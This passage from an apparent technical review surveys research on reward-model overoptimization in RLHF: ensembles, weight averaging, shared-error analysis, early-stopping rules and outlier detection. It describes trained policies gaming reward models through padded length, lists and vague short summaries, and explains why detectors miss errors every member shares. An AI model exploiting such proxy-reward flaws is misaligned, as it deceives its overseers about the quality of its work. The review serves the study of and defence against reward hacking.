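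The worst-case rule also requires the members' scores to share a common zero. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between a model's scores, so a member whose scores all happened to be low would supply the minimum every time. Gao and colleagues handled the same problem, when comparing reward models after their experiments, by shifting each model's scores so that the initial policy's responses averaged zero.

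### The models and the labels

The policy was the 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The reward models were also built from Pythia and had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and came from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a set of tools and data for simulating training on human feedback.

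After supervised training on 10,000 example answers, the policy wrote two responses to each instruction, and the gold model picked the better one. The full dataset covered 46,000 instructions. Coste and colleagues also made a second version with 25% of the labels flipped at random, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time. The trained reward models predicted 60% to 75% of held-out labels correctly.

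Each ensemble normally had five members, which differed only in their random seed. The seed set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. All five members started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same comparisons, including the same flipped labels. Coste and colleagues chose not to give each member a separate share of the data, because reward models trained on less data are worse. Sharing the data leaves few sources of disagreement between the members, and all five will learn any pattern that is consistent in the data.

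The label noise affects how much overoptimization occurs. Dubois and colleagues found that policies overoptimized when trained on human labels or on deliberately noisy simulated ones, but not when trained on the much more consistent labels of a single GPT-4 prompt. Coste and colleagues also had trouble producing overoptimization with best-of-n unless they added noise.

### Best-of-n results

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence by the usual formula. Generating and scoring the samples for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours.

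With the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy, compared with the average result of optimizing each of the five members alone. Neither conservative rule showed any overoptimization. Optimizing the ensemble's mean reward did lead to overoptimization with noisy labels, but the final score was still well above that of the single models.

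These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. The conference version of the paper (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) gives win rates, which are clearer. A win rate here is the share of comparisons in which the gold model scored the ensemble's answer above a single model's.

| Method and reward-model size | Label noise | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
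|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 44M | None | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| Best-of-n, 44M | 25% | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 7M | 25% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3B | 25% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 44M | None | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| PPO, 44M | 25% | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| PPO, 7M | 25% | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3B | 25% | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The 75% gain in gold score corresponds to a win rate of about 58%, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than the 75% suggests. In best-of-n, plain averaging achieved most of the benefit. In PPO with the smallest reward models, averaging won barely more than half the time, and only the conservative rules helped. One likely reason is that best-of-n can only choose among responses the initial policy writes, while PPO can gradually shift the policy toward responses that a faulty ensemble member overrates.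 The PPO figures are less certain because they varied by about three points depending on which single model was used for comparison.

An ensemble helps partly by protecting against an unlucky seed. Some single reward models held up well under optimization and others did not, and their accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict which would. The member with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize in best-of-n with clean labels, while members with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. If seeds matter this much, a developer cannot get the same protection by training five models and keeping the one that scores best on held-out comparisons.

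### PPO results

The PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, both conservative rules reduced overoptimization and finished with better gold scores than the other methods, but the gold score still declined late in training. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the decline without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced quality a good deal.

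Since optimization pressure is 1/β, the ensembles tolerated a nominal pressure of 100, compared with 5 for a single model. This is the paper's best argument for ensembles. They still needed a KL penalty, but a much weaker one was enough.

In the main comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each method the KL coefficient that produced its best final gold score. With noisy labels, the coefficient was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for every other method. They averaged these runs over three PPO seeds and used a single seed for most of the other PPO experiments.

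They also tracked how much the members disagreed during training. With clean labels, the variance among members nearly tripled under the mean rule. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times under the mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The growth under the mean is consistent with the policy drifting toward responses that some members overrated. The small growth under the penalty is weaker evidence, because training directly rewarded low variance. The scores in the last row of the worked example also have low variance.

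The results did not depend on careful tuning. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five and noticeably better than ensembles of three, and most reasonable values of λ worked. Ensembles still helped with more training data, with 35% label noise, and with reward models nearly as large as the policy.

Coste and colleagues also extended PPO to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and a KL coefficient of 0.01. The ensembles' gold scores stayed stable, and the researchers concluded that ensembling removes the need for early stopping. The experiment gives limited support for such a broad conclusion because it used one size of reward model, kept the KL penalty and checked only the gold score.

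### Later gold-reward tests

Dai and colleagues had less success with the same rules. They tried two four-member ensembles, one with the worst-case rule and one with the variance penalty, in the gold-reward test they also used for a constrained method. Both ensembles still overoptimized, and Dai and colleagues suggest that all members may overrate the same unfamiliar responses.

Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training the policy. They left open whether ensembles would help when developers keep gathering new labels, as many do. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using the same gold model and a smaller Pythia policy. In each of four rounds, they labelled responses from the latest policy and trained a new reward model.

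With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the models from all rounds gave no significant gain over using the newest one alone. Training a single model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better. With 160-million-parameter models, the mean and worst-case ensembles improved substantially and came close to the single model trained on all comparisons by the fourth round. The ensemble members came from different rounds and were trained on different responses, so the experiment does not directly test ensembles whose members differ only by seed. It does suggest that, where new labels are affordable, collecting them is a better first step than adding reward models.

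### Errors the gold model cannot reveal

Let G be the gold score of a response and H the quality people would recognise on careful reflection. Each member's score can then be written as

Rᵢ = H + (G − H) + (Rᵢ − G)

The term G − H is the gold model's own error. It is the same for every ensemble member, so it cancels out of the variance but remains in full in the mean and the minimum. The test cannot detect it either, because the final score comes from G.

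The gold model probably favours longer answers to some degree, though Coste and colleagues did not check how much. It learned from human preferences of the kind Dubois and colleagues collected, and they report that their crowdworkers preferred longer answers. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, answers averaged 278 characters before preference training and 570 with best-of-16. Gao and colleagues named the gap between labels and what people actually want as the main limitation of their test. They also warned that simulated results might not carry over to real settings, for instance because the simulation replaces human raters with a reward model, and reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

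The test can detect errors in the term Rᵢ − G even when all five members share them, because the gold score falls when the policy exploits them. The decline in gold score that remained under the conservative rules without a KL penalty suggests that the members shared some such errors. With the small penalty, the policy apparently avoided them.

Random label flips do not reproduce the human biases missing from the simulation. With a 25% flip rate, the better answer still wins three comparisons out of four, whatever the two answers look like, so the mistakes average out as the data grow. But a rater who consistently favours long answers keeps making the same mistake, and more data reinforce it in the reward model. Uniform flips are also a crude model of ordinary disagreement, since people disagree most about pairs of answers that are similar in quality. Aouad and colleagues instead drew their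 noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes mistakes more likely on such pairs.

### What the study did not measure

Coste and colleagues do not report average response lengths for ensembles or single models. Their appendices show sample answers to just two prompts. They also capped answers at 256 tokens, which would have hidden any growth beyond that point.

One of the prompts asks for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained by PPO on a single reward model wrote more than 200 words and repeatedly called the airport a major hub. Coste and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the reward model had come to favour length regardless of content. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote about half as much and repeated itself less. It still used more than 100 words to answer a question that needs one line, and it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city,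 when it is about 14 miles south. The sample is consistent with ensembles reducing the worst padding, but two prompts cannot establish an effect on length. Coste and colleagues are also generous in describing the conservative methods' answers as strong.

Coste and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or diversity. Dubois and colleagues describe the instructions in their dataset as relatively simple and single-turn, so a policy had no chance to give in to a user who pushed back.

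## Reward-model ensembles on human preferences: errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues trained their ensembles on a gold model's labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human comparisons and tracked several changes in the policy's behaviour. Their ensembles gave better results than single reward models. But the policy also learned behaviours that every ensemble member rewarded, and the ensembles did not limit these behaviours.

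### Twenty-five reward models per task

The study covered three tasks. In TL;DR, a common benchmark, the policy summarizes Reddit posts. In the helpfulness task, it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation. In the factual-consistency task, it summarizes news articles, and the reward measures whether the article supports the summary. The reward models for TL;DR and helpfulness learned from human comparisons, while those for factual consistency learned from pairs of texts labeled by whether one supports the other.

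Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

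They used these to build two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a pretraining ensemble come from different pretraining runs, while members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one run, as in Coste and colleagues' ensembles. To give the members' scores a common zero, they added a small penalty during reward-model training that pushed the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models for TL;DR averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences showed up only under optimization. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick an average of 2.21 points higher than a randomly drawn summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 when scored by models from other pretraining runs.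 Some of the apparent gain was therefore an error peculiar to one pretraining run, and an ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning would have missed much of it.

A likely reason is that pretraining determines most of a model's features for representing text, while fine-tuning on a modest number of comparisons mainly changes how the model weighs those features. If the features barely distinguish a relevant summary from an off-topic one, all five fine-tuned copies will have trouble telling the two apart. Two models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models from the same run.

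### Gains from pretraining diversity

The table gives best-of-n win rates for ensembles that average their members' scores, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for helpfulness. The selected response wins if a larger T5 reward model scores it above an ordinary response from the initial policy.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
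| TL;DR, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretraining ensembles came first in every row, but a single larger reward model can achieve much of the same gain. On TL;DR, five 770-million-parameter models from different pretraining runs did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model (85.0% against 85.3%), although the ensemble had slightly more parameters in total. In the same comparison on helpfulness, the ensemble did slightly better.

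The choice of aggregation rule mattered less than in the simulation. The plain mean was usually the best or nearly the best, and the conservative rules were slightly better only with the smaller models on TL;DR.

The researchers also used PPO to train policies to approximate convergence at several KL penalty strengths. On TL;DR, with 770-million-parameter reward models and a weak penalty (β = 0.01), policies trained against the pretraining ensemble scored 2.04 under the larger reward model, compared with 1.56 for the fine-tuning ensemble and 1.43 for single models. With 220-million-parameter reward models, policies overoptimized under every method. Weakening the penalty from β = 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the score from −0.40 to −1.78 for single models and from −0.37 to −0.82 for the pretraining ensemble.

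The larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the ensemble members, so it probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a second evaluator, a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not seen those comparisons. It also favoured ensembles but found more overoptimization. The win rates it assigned fell at high KL divergence in cases where the larger reward model had shown no decline, which illustrates the weakness of the gold-reward test described in the previous section.

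Ensembles barely improved factual consistency, and pretraining diversity hardly mattered there. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Habits that every member rewarded

To look for shared errors, the researchers tracked five features of the policy's output during PPO training. They used 770-million-parameter reward models and compared the pretraining ensemble with its individual members.

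In the helpfulness task, about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons contained a list, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected responses. After training with the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers contained one. Three of the five members produced a similar rise when used alone as the reward model.

Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. In the human comparisons, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more, so training had greatly exaggerated two weak tendencies. Training for factual consistency, by contrast, quickly made summaries shorter and less likely to contain numbers, presumably because a summary with few specific claims is less likely to be judged inconsistent.

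The growth in lists is harder to explain because labellers had shown no preference for them. It is still consistent with the covariance identity, which applies to the responses the policy currently writes, not the original comparisons. For example, the reward models might have learned to give higher scores to responses that make several distinct points, and a list makes those points easy to see.

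In the TL;DR run that doubled summary length, the evaluation score from the larger reward model was the highest for any pretraining ensemble of that size that used averaging. The score was also still rising with optimization pressure at the setting that produced the lists, so a developer who used it to choose the KL penalty would have chosen the longer summaries.

None of the five features concerns sycophancy or the variety of a policy's answers, so this experiment offers no direct evidence about either. Sycophancy is a plausible shared error, since reward models commonly favour agreement with the user.

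### Why members agree far from their data

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the result by where ensemble members tend to disagree. Members give different scores to responses near the boundary between good and bad, where small changes in training change the judgment. Far from the training data, where optimization moves the policy, they can all extrapolate the same trend.

A simple example shows why conservative rules may not help. Suppose five reward models have learned bonuses of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points per word. The policy now writes a summary 50 words longer than any in the training data, and the extra words add nothing. The mean bonus is 5.0 points. Using the lowest score instead still leaves a bonus of 4.0, and subtracting the standard deviation of 0.7 from the mean leaves 4.3. The members disagree more as the summary grows, but the mean bonus grows seven times as fast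 as the standard deviation.

Adding members to an ensemble would not remove an error they all share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that if the members' errors average out to zero, a policy trained on a growing ensemble approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward r*. If the members share an error c, the ensemble's mean approaches r* + c instead. By the formula for the optimal policy, training then weights each response by an extra factor of exp(c/β), beyond the factor for its true reward. With β = 0.5, a shared two-point bonus for lists would multiply the odds of a list over an equally good answer without one by about 55, however many reward models were averaged.

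### Effective ensemble size

Most errors are neither fully shared nor fully independent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection averaging gives in between. They treat each member's score as the true quality plus an error, after allowing for offsets that are constant for a prompt and so cannot affect which response wins. Suppose there are J members, each error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The error of the mean score then has variance

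Var(mean error) = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With independent errors, this is σ²/J. With correlated errors, it levels off at ρσ² as J grows. Afrin and Shihab define the effective size as the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the errors of five reward models each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average is σ² · (0.2 + 0.48) = 0.68σ², and the effective ensemble size is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Averaging the five models removes about a third of the error variance, whereas it would remove four-fifths if their errors were independent.

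| Error correlation ρ | Effective size, 5 members | Effective size, 20 members | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, going from five members to twenty barely helps. Halving the correlation helps much more, even with five members. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that an ensemble of five models from different pretraining runs beats an ensemble of five from the same run.

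The same setup gives the average disagreement, measured as the variance among the members' scores for a response:

Average disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

In the five-member example this is 0.32σ². The disagreement and the variance of the mean's error always add up to σ², so at a given σ² a rise in correlation lowers the first by exactly as much as it raises the second. A rule that penalizes disagreement therefore gets weaker as shared errors get larger.

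### Why detecting a shared error takes an outside anchor

Suppose all five reward models score long answers two points above short ones. The long answers may be two points better, or they may be no better and every model overrates them by two points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on those scores can tell the cases apart. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores, and the disagreements between models, unchanged.

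Only information from outside the ensemble can show whether all its members share an error. Afrin and Shihab call the source of this information an anchor. It could be a human rating, a program that checks an answer exactly, or a separate judge. But noise in the anchor can look just like a shared error. If the anchor underrates a response by one point, every ensemble member appears to overrate it by an extra point.

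A second anchor can correct for this. The researchers measure the members' errors against each anchor separately and take the covariance of the two sets, so that noise specific to one anchor cancels. The correction fails if both anchors make the same mistakes, so an exact checker and a language-model judge would be a better pair than two language-model judges that both favour length.

### More candidates expose more of the error

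An average error says little about the response that wins a search, because the search favours responses with errors in their favour. Afrin and Shihab consider a best-of-K search that keeps the candidate with the highest mean score. Leaving out the constant offset for the prompt, they prove that

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v · log K)

Overstatement is how far the winner's score exceeds its true quality. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the mean's error. On average, the winner's true quality falls short of the best available candidate's by at most twice the same bound.

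In the five-member example, v is 0.68σ², so the overstatement bound is 1.9σ for 16 candidates and 2.7σ for 256. With independent errors, v would be 0.2σ² and the bounds would be 1.1σ and 1.5σ. Squaring the number of candidates multiplies the bound by √2, about 1.4. This slow growth depends on the assumption that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. A loophole that produces a few wildly overrated responses would violate that assumption.

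The theorem also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors stay within the same limits at every step. Afrin and Shihab state that it does not cover a policy whose training changes the responses so much that the errors fall outside those limits. Eisenstein and colleagues' PPO runs look like such a case.

### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab audited five publicly available reward models from three model families. Two small language models each wrote 32 candidate responses per prompt, and a separate reward model from the Llama family served as the anchor. Panels of four had an effective size of only about 1.5.

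Compared with a single reward model, the panels of four reduced overstatement by 33% for one generator and 46% for the other, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble can therefore make the winning score more accurate without choosing a much better response. These figures are rough because the researchers tested just one panel of four and measured every error against a noisy anchor. By their analysis, that noise counts as shared error, so the panels' true effective size may have been higher.

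A second audit used grade-school maths problems, where an exact check can show whether an answer is correct. The researchers formed all 31 possible panels from the five reward models and had each panel choose one of 32 answers to each problem. On average, the full panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

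On 120 test problems, the five-member ensemble's mean score picked a correct answer 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. The task was hard for any ensemble because the small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right. None of the five alternatives to the plain mean chose reliably better answers. These alternatives included taking the minimum score, penalizing uncertainty and weighting members based on their error covariances.

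The researchers also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for this task, using 80 problems they had set aside. The guarantee was too loose to rule anything out, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs of answers. The prospects are worse for open-ended prompts, where no exact check exists. Two candidate anchors from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Length and sycophancy also matter most in open-ended responses, but the audits measured neither.

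Choosing ensemble members from different model families does not guarantee that their errors will differ. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine language-model judges from seven families were equivalent to about two independent votes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average judgment of four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, as the reward in training on maths problems. The averaged reward rose more smoothly than a single evaluator's. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the reward kept rising.

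### Averaging and merging weights

A five-member ensemble has to run five reward models on every response, and pretraining each member separately costs far more. Several groups have looked for cheaper versions. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models and then averaged their weights into one:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M)/M

The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks usually produces a useless network, because the same weight plays a different role in each. It works here because all the models start from the same pretrained network and their weights stay close enough that averages of them also work well. Ramé and colleagues vary the learning rate, the order of the data and the checkpoint from which fine-tuning starts so that the models still differ.

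Because its members cannot come from separate pretraining runs, the method excludes the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Its main advantage should be in handling random labelling mistakes. Ramé and colleagues argue that each run memorizes wrongly labelled comparisons in its own way, and that averaging the weights keeps what the runs have in common. Averaging should not help with shortcuts that labellers share, such as the preferences for length, bullet points and politeness that Ramé and colleagues mention.

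On summarization, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by a separate preference model. Averaging more reward models, from two up to ten, also kept a held-out reward high for longer, although it eventually declined. Both results measure overall quality without separating it from length. In *Search Engine Journal*, Montti quotes the paper's caveat that WARM does not remove all biases in preference data.

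In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the diversity inside one reward model. They make eight copies, called "experts", of a fine-tuned language model's feed-forward layers, which transform each token's representation separately. One expert processes every token, while a router sends each token to a few of the other seven. After training the model on human comparisons, they merge the experts into a single set of layers, giving 75% of the weight to the expert that processes every token.

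The merged model took about two hours to train and ran as fast as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took about four hours and ran four times slower. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 nano, a policy trained with the best version of the merged model won 36% of the time against one trained with an ordinary reward model, lost 21% and tied the rest. Against a policy trained with an averaging ensemble, it won 22% and lost 18%. A policy trained with a version that used fewer experts per token lost to the ensemble-trained policy more often than it won.

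In Fu and Xue's experiment, the gold reward still fell after its peak, though it stayed well above the gold reward achieved with an ordinary reward model. Their gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the proxy, so it was poorly suited to detecting a bias the two shared. Every expert starts as a copy of the same layers and is trained on the same data, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent. Fu and Xue name length as a superficial pattern that an expert might exploit, but they don't report measuring length, sycophancy or diversity.

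### Discounting fragile scores

Another approach keeps a single reward model and gives less weight to scores that a small change in the model would reverse. In GRPO-style training, a response's advantage is its score minus its group's average, and the sign determines whether the response gains or loses probability. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how far the reward model's final layer would have to move before the sign of the advantage flipped:

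Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

A is the advantage, h is the list of features the reward model computes for the response, and h̄ is the average of h over the group. Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the required margin. A response with a robust advantage, meaning Δ is much larger than ε, keeps nearly all its weight. If Δ is smaller than ε, the factor is negative, and training pushes the response in the opposite direction.

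The method did well in several gold-reward tests. On TL;DR, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained with it wrote summaries that beat human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary training and 6% for a variance-penalized ensemble of three. Each training step took no longer than in ordinary training. The method's final gold reward was also higher than the ordinary run's peak, so stopping that run at its peak would not have matched it.

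The method did less well in other comparisons. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, its win rate was 66%, compared with 67% for ordinary training and 78% for Dai and colleagues' penalty on implausible words. With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the gold reward collapsed, as it did under ordinary training. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage because its three members were smaller than the single reward model, and Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles of three did noticeably worse than ensembles of four.

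The formula shows why a systematic bias could escape this method. The final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features with weights w, so A equals w · (h − h̄). Substituting this into the formula gives

Δ = ‖w‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between w and the response's difference from the group. The result does not depend on whether w is right, or on how far the response is from the training data. If w has picked up a strong preference for length, a response that stands out mainly for its length can have a small angle and so count as reliable. Ono and colleagues' main results cover gold reward, win rates and errors in the advantage's sign, but not length, sycophancy or diversity.

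### Sending unfamiliar comparisons to a stronger judge

Eisenstein and colleagues recommended that future work measure uncertainty by distance from the training data instead of by disagreement between ensemble members. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reward model that compares two responses directly. The model's final layer records which regions of feature space the training comparisons covered, and its uncertainty grows outside them. Only pairs whose uncertainty passes a threshold go to an outside judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

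The researchers first tested this on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs with known correct choices. Its hard subset pits subtle differences in content against misleading differences in style. The results are accuracy rates:

| Who judges the pair | All pairs | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 68.0% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 for a random 44% | 77.1% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 for the most uncertain 44% | 81.9% | 65.3% |
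| DeepSeek-R1 only | 88.1% | 78.9% |

The reward model did worse than chance on the hard subset, so style was misleading it. Sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge corrected more of these errors than sending random pairs, with the same number of judge calls. The remaining gap of almost 14 points to DeepSeek-R1 shows that many errors occurred on pairs where the reward model's uncertainty was low. A bias in the training comparisons would produce such errors, because the reward model was trained on many similar examples.

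The benefit in training was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and sent up to 18% of comparisons to the judge. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, was 29.8%, compared with 28.1% without the judge and 28.5% when they sent the judge a similar number of randomly chosen comparisons.

Xu and colleagues did not report response lengths, so the only evidence on length growth comes from AlpacaEval's two win rates, one raw and one adjusted for length. The raw rate was 1.3 points higher than the adjusted one for the initial policy, 2.0 points higher after training with the reward model alone, and 2.5 points higher with the most use of the judge. Growing responses would widen the gap in this way, but differences this small could also be noise.

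## Rules for stopping a training run early and choosing a checkpoint

A real training run has no gold score to show when quality peaks, so developers need another signal to decide when to stop. Researchers have proposed using the slope of the learned reward, the share of unusual responses, or the score on a separate evaluation.

### Stopping before the worst case gets worse

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derived a stopping rule that prevents true reward from falling during training if the developer knows roughly how far the learned reward is from the true one. Their proof covers Markov decision processes, a standard model of reinforcement learning in which an agent moves among a finite set of states by choosing actions that each earn a reward.

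The proof represents a policy by its occupancy measure η, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is then a weighted sum:

J(π) = η · R

R lists the reward for each action in each state. The possible values of η form a many-sided solid with flat faces, and a reward corresponds to a direction in the same space. Two rewards that point in the same direction rank all policies identically, so the angle between them measures how much they disagree. (The angle leaves out any part of a reward that is the same for every policy.)

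Suppose training always moves η in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. Inside the solid, this is the proxy's own direction, and true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. Eventually η reaches a face and can go no further that way. It then moves along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest, which may lower true reward. The path changes direction again at each new face, and the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next.

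If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy R₁, the proxy gain per unit of distance is ‖R₁‖ cos φ. Suppose the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. In the worst case it points away from the step, at an angle of φ + θ, and the step lowers true reward if this exceeds 90°. That is possible exactly when cos φ < sin θ, so the rule is to stop as soon as the next step would have

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

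The table applies the rule to a made-up path with three stretches. Both rewards have length 1 and θ is 30°, so the threshold is 0.5. The last two columns show the lowest and highest gains in true reward that the angle allows.

| Stretch | Proxy gain per unit moved | True gain, worst case | True gain, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.11 | 0.80 |

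The run stops before the third stretch because true reward could fall there, although it could also rise by 0.80 per unit. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the proxy's slope keeps declining, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

### The cost of the guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated processes. For each environment, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs without early stopping, and in none of the runs with it.

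Stopping early lost an average of about 10% of the attainable true reward in the random environments and 44% in a grid bordered by a cliff. In the random environments, the median loss was only about 0.1%, but the worst runs lost almost all of the attainable reward.

Most runs would never have had a drop, so stopping them early could only lose reward. Even in the runs that would have had a drop, stopping early did not always help. The researchers fitted a line relating the reward lost by stopping to the size of the drop avoided. According to this line, which fits loosely, stopping gained reward on average only when the drop would have exceeded about a fifth of the full range.

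The researchers knew the angle between the rewards because they had created both. A developer would have to estimate it, and the run would stop sooner than necessary if the estimate were too high. The guarantee would no longer hold if the estimate were too low.

That estimate would be hard to make even in the simplest language-model case, a single prompt with a single response. The occupancy measure is then the probability of each response, and cos θ is the correlation between proxy and true reward across all possible responses, weighted equally. A correlation of 0.87 gives an angle of 30°, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 60°. At 60°, the run must stop once the slope falls below 87% of its maximum. But most possible responses are gibberish that no policy would write, so the correlation on a policy's actual responses may be quite different.

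Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments and approximating η from sampled behaviour, though they warn that the samples may be expensive and noisy. They also suggest that when the run reaches the threshold, the developer could collect more information about the true reward, improve the proxy and continue training instead of stopping. Wolf and colleagues found that new labels helped more than extra reward models, which gives this idea some support.

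The guarantee covers total true reward, not its components. Even if true reward includes a penalty for sycophancy, sycophancy can rise throughout the run as long as other improvements outweigh the penalty.

### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposed a signal that developers can compute while training a language model. It comes from the paper's reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the score from that vector. The possible vectors make up InfoRM's latent space. InfoRM's training objective favours vectors that predict human preferences and penalizes any other information they contain about the response.

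The detector, called Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), takes four steps:

1. Compute the vectors for a set of responses from the initial policy, and find their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. Compute the vector s for each response from the policy in training, and its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Find the probability of a distance at least that large if the initial vectors follow a normal distribution, in which case d² follows a chi-squared distribution. Flag the response if this probability is below a cutoff such as 1%.
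4. Divide the number of flagged responses by the total. The result is the MOP.

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which the initial responses barely vary. Suppose each response's vector has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 among the initial responses. A response that is 0.5 above the mean on both has d² = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25. The 1% cutoff for two numbers is 9.2, so the detector flags the response, almost entirely because of the second number. In Miao and colleagues' tests, ordinary Euclidean distance and cosine distance were much worse at separating bad responses from good ones.

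To check what the outliers were, the researchers had GPT-4 label a response as reward hacking if it was severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or largely off topic. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses labeled as reward hacking were much farther from the initial policy's responses than other responses were. When the policy trained against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in the run, then rose sharply.

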